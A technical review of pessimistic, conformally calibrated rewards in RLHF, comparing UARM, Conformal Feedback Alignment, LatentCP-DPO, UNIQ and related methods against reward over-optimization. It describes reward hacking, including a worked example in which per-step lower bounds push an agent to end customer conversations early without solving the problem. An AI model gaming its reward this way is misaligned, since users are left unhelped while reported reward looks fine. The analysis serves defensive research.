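When a reward model is unreliable, some developers train the policy on a pessimistic reward, which is lower than the prediction by an amount that grows with uncertainty. The lower end of a conformal interval seems a natural choice, because the calibration errors determine how far below the prediction it lies. However, using it changes what the policy learns only if the interval's width varies between outputs. The interval must also keep its coverage as training changes the policy, or it won't protect the policy from overestimated rewards.

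### When the width is constant

The basic conformal procedure gives every episode the same half-width q. If q is 1.8 points, predictions of 8, 6 and 5 become lower bounds of 6.2, 4.2 and 3.2. The ranking is the same, so best-of-N selection picks the same response. GRPO also makes the same update. As Pan and colleagues set out, it gives each response in a group the advantage

(r − μ) / σ,

where r is the response's predicted reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting 1.8 from every reward lowers μ by 1.8 and leaves r − μ and σ unchanged. The best policy under the usual KL penalty doesn't change either. Its ratio becomes proportional to exp(λ(f − q)), and the factor exp(−λq) cancels when the probabilities for each prompt are scaled to add up to 1.

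Subtracting a constant from the predicted reward does matter if one of the options has a known reward. Suppose that handing a request to a human always earns 6 points, while the agent settling it has a predicted reward of 7 and a lower bound of 5.2. The agent would settle the request itself if it used the prediction, but would hand it over if it used the lower bound.

If the reward model scores every step of an episode and the developer subtracts q from each score, an episode of T steps loses qT points, so the agent gains by finishing early. Suppose each step has a predicted reward of 0.5 and q is 0.6. Extending a conversation from 10 steps to 20 raises its total predicted reward from 5 to 10 but lowers the sum of its lower bounds from −1 to −2. An agent trained on the lower bounds would learn to end conversations as soon as possible, whether or not it had solved the customer's problem. Calibrating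 on the total reward of an episode avoids this, because the developer then subtracts q only once.

The lower bound can change which outputs the policy prefers only if the interval's width varies between outputs. Suppose the half-width is 2u(x), where u(x) estimates uncertainty. A refund with a predicted reward of 7 and u = 0.4 has a lower bound of 6.2. A credit with a predicted reward of 8 and u = 1.5 has a lower bound of 5, so training on the lower bound favours the refund despite its lower predicted reward.

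The interval is also wider when experts disagree, but their disagreement is no reason to avoid an output. Suppose two settlements have the same average label of 7, and the reward model predicts both averages perfectly. If the labels are normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 points, the 90% lower bounds are 6.4 and 4.4. A policy trained on these bounds learns to prefer the settlement that experts agree on more, even though the average labels are equal.

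Weighted conformal prediction also makes the width vary, because an output with a larger policy ratio gets a wider interval, which becomes infinite once the ratio is large enough. The lower bound would therefore penalize an output simply because the policy had become more likely to produce it. A KL penalty does much the same, but the lower bound would drop suddenly to the bottom of the scale when the interval became infinite. The penalty would also change after every update, so training could push the policy away from an output when its interval became infinite and back toward it once the ratio had fallen.

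### What coverage guarantees about the average reward

Let Y be the expert's label for one of the trained policy's outputs and L its lower bound, and suppose both lie between 0 and B. When the bound holds, Y − L is at least 0. When it fails, Y − L is at least −B. If the bound fails on at most a share α of the policy's outputs, then

average of Y ≥ average of L − αB.

For the refund agent, B is 10, so if the 90% lower bounds average 6.2, the true average reward is at least 5.2. The inequality can't be improved without further assumptions, because it holds with equality when the bound is always 10 and the label is 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The true average is then 9, one point below the average bound. The result concerns the average label, even though each bound is for a single expert's label.

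The guarantee requires a large deduction from the predicted reward. Suppose again that label noise and model error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the total error has a standard deviation of 1.41. The 90% lower bound is 1.8 points below the prediction, and subtracting αB lowers it by another point. The total deduction is about 2.8 points, and no other value of α makes it much smaller. To prove that training improved the agent, a developer who knows the reference policy's average label would need the new policy's average prediction to exceed it by more than 2.8 points.

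A developer with fresh labels from the trained policy can estimate its true average reward more simply by averaging them. With 50 labels and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.28 points. The inequality is therefore most useful for policies that experts have not yet scored, where coverage depends on the policy ratios or on an assumed limit to the shift.

The lower bound's coverage has to hold under the trained policy. In the earlier example with normal errors, a nominal 90% lower bound failed on 39% of outputs at a KL divergence of 1 nat and on 76% at 4 nats. On a 10-point scale, the amount to subtract from the average bound would rise from 1 point at the nominal 10% failure rate to 3.9 points at 1 nat and 7.6 points at 4 nats.

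The same inequality explains why pessimism can help training. Suppose the trained policy has the highest average lower bound of all the policies available. Compared with any other policy, its average label is then lower by at most

the other policy's average of Y − L, plus αB.

The lower bounds must therefore be valid for the trained policy's outputs and close to the labels for a good policy's outputs. Wide intervals are harmless if they occur only on outputs that a good policy does not have to produce.

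However, the winner's curse applies to lower bounds too, because training favours outputs whose bounds are too high. If the interval widths are computed from the calibration labels, the policy also depends on those labels. This dependence can reduce coverage, as it does when a developer chooses a policy by its intervals. Conformal policy control accounts for the dependence by limiting the policy instead of lowering the reward.

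### How four systems use calibration

Four systems from 2026 use conformal calibration in training, but none uses the lower end of an interval as the reward. UARM (Pan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of responses with wide intervals. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights preference pairs by the estimated reliability of their answers. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy against the least favourable reward differences that fit a conformal set. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal calibration to rescale the disagreement among several value estimates.

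| System | What it calibrates | What enters training | Guarantee that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UARM (Pan and colleagues) | Intervals for the labels of responses | The interval's width, as a weight on each response | Coverage for responses exchangeable with the calibration data |
| Conformal Feedback Alignment (Chen and colleagues) | Sets of a language model's answers | A weight on each preference pair | Coverage of the answer sets, but nothing about the weights |
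| LatentCP-DPO (Liu and colleagues) | Sets of likely preferences | The worst case over reward differences that fit the set | Coverage for pairs like the calibration pairs, if the preference model is correct |
| UNIQ (Upadhyay) | The size of errors on logged steps | Disagreement between value networks, divided by that size | None for the value of any particular state |

### Weighting by uncertainty

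UARM converts the width of each response's interval into a noise variance, nᵢ = (widthᵢ / 1.645)² for 90% intervals. It then subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of its predicted rewards. The result, s², is meant to be the variance due to real differences in quality, and the method keeps it slightly above zero. The new advantage is

s² / (s² + nᵢ) × (rᵢ − μ) / s.

The first factor is close to 1 for a narrow interval and close to 0 for a very wide one.

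In the earlier example of a request for a brief tip, the useful answer has a predicted reward of 8 and an ordinary advantage of −0.15, while the overrated answer has a predicted reward of 20 and an ordinary advantage of +1.66. Suppose the overrated answer's interval is 16 points wide and the other answers' intervals are 2 points wide. UARM lowers the overrated answer's advantage to +0.42, but it also lowers the useful answer's advantage to −0.21. The useful answer's advantage stays negative because the formula still uses the unweighted mean, which the overrated answer has raised.

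Training on the lower ends of the same intervals instead would give the overrated response a reward of 12 and the useful answer a reward of 7, and the group's mean would fall to 6.25. The useful answer's advantage would then be about +0.2, but the overrated response would keep an advantage of about +1.5. UARM is also not strictly pessimistic, since it weakens negative advantages as well as positive ones. If the reward model is unsure about a response with a low predicted reward, UARM discourages that response less than GRPO would, whereas a lower bound would reduce its reward further.

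The conversion from width to variance is also questionable. For normally distributed labels, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Dividing the full width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation, so the formula overstates the variance by a factor of four. The width also includes disagreement between experts, which adds no noise to the predictions the formula corrects. If the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the predictions, s is close to zero and the group has almost no influence on training. When all the widths are equal, the advantages keep the same proportions as in GRPO, and only the size of the group's update changes.

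In the HelpSteer test by Pan and colleagues, UARM's R² on the most certain half of the responses was 0.543, so its predictions explained 54% of the variance in the labels. The best alternatives, two methods without a conformal step, both reached 0.527. UARM also led on UltraFeedback (0.794 to 0.770) and PKU-SafeRLHF (0.985 to 0.955).

These results show that the widths carry some information about accuracy, but the improvement on HelpSteer is small. In the abstract, the authors report less reward hacking and better downstream alignment, but their results table covers only offline prediction, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work. Their coverage theorem assumes exchangeability, which is lost as the policy changes. Even with perfect coverage, the theorem would not guarantee anything about the weighted advantages.

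Conformal Feedback Alignment applies its weights to the preference data instead. For each prompt, the method builds two conformal sets of answers, with 50% and 80% coverage. An answer has a low nonconformity score if the language model gives it a high probability or produces it often when sampled repeatedly. A preference pair's weight depends on which sets contain its two answers. This weight multiplies the pair's loss when the developer trains a reward model or trains the policy directly on preferences.

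Coverage describes a set of answers as a whole. An 80% set contains a correct answer for at least 80% of prompts, but this does not mean each answer in it has an 80% chance of being correct. Chen and colleagues treat a higher-coverage set as more reliable, but with a fixed score, the 80% set contains every answer in the 50% set and adds only less typical ones.

With 100 calibration examples per dataset, the weights raised scores over unweighted training in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and training method. The gains were 0.31 to 1.62 points on a 100-point scale, with GPT-4o as the judge. Unweighted preference training itself improved on supervised fine-tuning by 0.5 to 2.7 points. Liu and colleagues later adapted the weights to a dataset with fixed candidate answers and found almost no difference from unweighted training. Their adaptation left out the method's step of generating new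 answers, so it isn't a full replication.

### The worst case over preferences

LatentCP-DPO uses preferences instead of numerical scores, so it infers a range for the difference between two responses' rewards. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the first response is preferred with probability S(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its reward minus the second's.

The method first trains a pilot policy on some of the preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It then calibrates the pilot's predictions on other labelled pairs. For a new pair, the conformal set of possible winners contains the first response, the second, both or neither. The set omits the expert's preferred response with probability at most γ.

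The next step turns this set into a range of reward differences. The range includes every difference for which the Bradley–Terry model gives the set a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε = γ/α. With γ = 0.04 and α = 0.3, ε is 0.133. Under the true reward differences, the probability that a preference falls outside the set is at most 4% on average. By Markov's inequality, this probability can exceed 13.3% for at most 30% of pairs, so the range contains the true difference with probability at least 70%. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong by an average total variation distance of Δ, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from α to α(1 + Δ/γ). With these settings, Δ = 0.04 would double the bound to 60%.

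The final policy trains on new pairs that need no labels. Let z be the reward difference implied by the policy, which is the KL coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two responses' log policy ratios. For each pair, training maximizes the following objective:

| Conformal set | Objective | Preference probability that maximizes it |
|---|---|---|
| First response only | log S(z) − ε × max(z, 0) | 1 − ε for the first response |
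| Second response only | log S(−z) − ε × max(−z, 0) | 1 − ε for the second response |
| Both or neither | log S(−\|z\|) | 50% for each |

The first two rows assume that ε is below 0.5. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the probability of the preferred response towards 1, but this objective stops at 87% when ε is 0.133. For positive z, the first objective equals (1 − ε) log S(z) + ε log S(−z), which treats the preference as wrong with probability ε. Pessimism here is therefore label smoothing, a known remedy for noisy labels, and the conformal step determines which pairs get a preference direction.

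Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, with a version of the method for full rankings. They measured how many of the 720 possible rankings of six responses a conformal set had to include. Across 50 coverage levels from 75% to 95%, the sets were on average 2.78% smaller than with DPO, and pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. At about 90% coverage, the sets still contained most of the rankings, 437 compared with 448 for DPO. A separate reward model also gave slightly higher scores to responses from the model trained with this method than to DPO's on 128 prompts.

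A test with noisy labels gave stronger evidence that the method prevents overfitting. The researchers reversed 20% of the training preferences in HelpSteer2 and trained a model with 500 million parameters. Between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. But stopping DPO after the fourth pass would have given almost the same accuracy.

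Liu and colleagues also prove that the conformal step can leave a permanent bias. In a worst case that they construct, there is a positive probability that the policy falls short of the best one by at least a constant times

d/n + (1 − 2ε)² × (γ + 1/m),

where d measures the complexity of the policy class, n is the number of unlabelled pairs and m is the number of calibration labels. The first term vanishes as n grows, but the second does not. If experts prefer the first response 70% of the time, for instance, neither 87% nor 50% is the right target, and more unlabelled pairs only help the policy match the wrong target more closely.

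A simulation showed this pattern, with the policy's shortfall falling from 0.000566 with 128 unlabelled pairs to 0.0000273 with about a million, close to a permanent minimum of 0.0000266. The bias was tiny in that simulation, but it shows that pessimism causes some shortfall that unlabelled data can't remove.

Their upper bound on the shortfall includes a coefficient that measures how well the preference data control errors on responses from policies in the class. Policy ratios raise the same difficulty.

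### Pessimism without a coverage guarantee

Pessimistic rewards don't require conformal prediction. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a full probability distribution for each response's reward. They imagine an adversary who can replace this distribution with a less favourable one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The resulting reward is

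−β log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where the average is over the original distribution. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reward is μ − σ²/(2β).

Three common ways of combining several reward models are special cases or approximations of the same formula. A very large β gives the mean of their predictions, and a β close to zero gives the lowest prediction. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean is exact if the predictions are normally distributed and approximate otherwise. For simplicity, the paper uses the KL coefficient from policy training as β, so the size of the penalty needs no separate tuning.

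This penalty behaves differently from a conformal lower bound. With β = 1 and normally distributed rewards, the two compare as follows:

| Standard deviation of the reward | Penalty σ²/(2β) | Probability that the reward is above the penalized value | Subtraction for a 90% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 69% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 93% | 3.84 |

The variance penalty barely lowers the reward for fairly certain responses but sharply lowers it for very uncertain ones. It is not designed to keep coverage constant. It is also very sensitive to the scale of σ, since doubling σ quadruples the penalty. Hahami and colleagues call calibration essential when the coefficient is set by theory, and they note that the variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%.

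Another approach penalizes unfamiliar responses without estimating the size of the reward model's error. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network is less accurate on unusual responses, so they used its squared error as a penalty. Best-of-N selection subtracts a multiple of this penalty from each response's predicted reward and picks the response with the highest result.

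They trained the network on responses to GSM8K and tested it there and on two harder benchmarks. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote the responses. The accuracy of the selected response at N = 512 was:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

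On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with a smaller N, then fell, so the penalty prevented most of the loss from over-optimization. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty seems to work partly by favouring answers in the expected format. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 had a wrong answer and lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

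Familiarity is not the same as accuracy. Networks with the reward model's full architecture reproduced its features with about half the error of smaller networks, but they didn't detect bad responses better. Accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2% with the full architecture and 81.3% to 82.2% with the smaller networks. The penalty doesn't give a probability that the adjusted reward is below the true one, but this study did measure whether the selected responses were correct, which UARM's results table doesn't include.

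*RewardUQ* (2026) compares three ways to compute lower bounds for reward models: ensembles, random dropout and a Bayesian output layer. No method was best across all the datasets and model sizes, and the choice of starting model often mattered more than the method. Like the tests of UARM, the comparison used fixed datasets and did not train policies on the bounds.

### Calibration as a way to set the scale

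Even without a coverage guarantee, conformal calibration might be useful for putting uncertainty on a common scale across tasks. A disagreement of 0.5 between reward models could mean a large error on one task and a small one on another. Calibration accounts for this by comparing the disagreement with actual errors on held-out data. *UNIQ* is the most direct test of this idea.

UNIQ is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates the value of each state, the total future reward expected from it. IQL fits these values as expectiles, averages that weight errors in the two directions unequally. At an expectile of 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which makes the estimates optimistic.

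Upadhyay trains three value networks at each of several expectiles and measures how much the three at 0.7 disagree. On a held-out fifth of the data, the method computes how far each state's value is from the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It divides the disagreement by the 90% conformal quantile of these errors and uses a lower, more cautious expectile for states where the result is larger. It also subtracts κ times the unscaled disagreement from the value of the next state.

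The conformal guarantee applies to the one-step errors in the held-out data, not to the true values of states. Dividing the disagreement by the quantile doesn't extend the guarantee to those values, and the paper describes this step as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. The divisor is the same for every state, so it doesn't change which states seem most uncertain.

On nine simulated locomotion tasks, UNIQ's average normalized score was 85.2 and IQL's was 81.6. The gain ranged from 0.1 to 8.1 points across tasks. Two methods that use more memory scored 89.7 and 92.9. UNIQ's penalty κ was 0 for two tasks and 0.5 for the other seven, so the penalty still needed tuning for each task, even with calibration.

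The paper's tests of individual components suggest that conformal scaling contributed little. They used four tasks and one random seed:

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method, with a penalty chosen for each task | 59.4 |
| One value network, so no disagreement to measure | 59.1 |
| No penalty, two runs | 56.1 and 57.6 |
| κ = 1, fixed expectile | 49.0 |
| κ = 1, with conformal scaling | 47.5 |
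| κ = 1, without conformal scaling | 45.2 |

The main text compares the full method's score of 59.4 with 45.2 without scaling, but those settings also have different penalties. With the same penalty, the difference is 2.3 points. Two runs of what appears to be the same setting without a penalty differ by 1.5 points, so one seed cannot establish a 2.3-point gain. A fixed expectile, which doesn't use the conformal quantile, did slightly better than either. The 59.4 is also hard to interpret because the stated setting was κ = 0.5, but the scores on three tasks are identical to those for κ = 1.

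Conformal scaling could still be useful in practice, because the best-of-N method of Yu and colleagues requires the developer to choose what multiple of the penalty to subtract. Conformal calibration could set this multiple from 50 randomly selected labels, by dividing each overestimate by the penalty and taking the usual quantile. Tuning it directly would require the true rewards of the responses selected at each setting. However, the multiple that gives 90% coverage on ordinary responses may not be the one that selects the best response. In Yu and colleagues' GSM8K tests, multiples of 0.6 and 0.8 gave similar final accuracies of 80.2% and 81.0%, so precise scaling may not matter much there.

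Calibration on the reference policy also doesn't account for how the errors change during training. In the example with normal errors, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 2 points by the time the policy has moved 4 nats from the reference policy. The standard deviation of the errors stays at 1 point, so a penalty scaled to it would not grow. Recalibrating on fresh labels from the new policy would correct for the average overestimate by lowering every bound by about 2 points. But if the interval width is constant, the lower bounds would still rank the responses in the same order. To steer the policy away from the overrated responses, the developer needs an uncertainty estimate that is higher for those responses, or a reward model retrained on the new labels.
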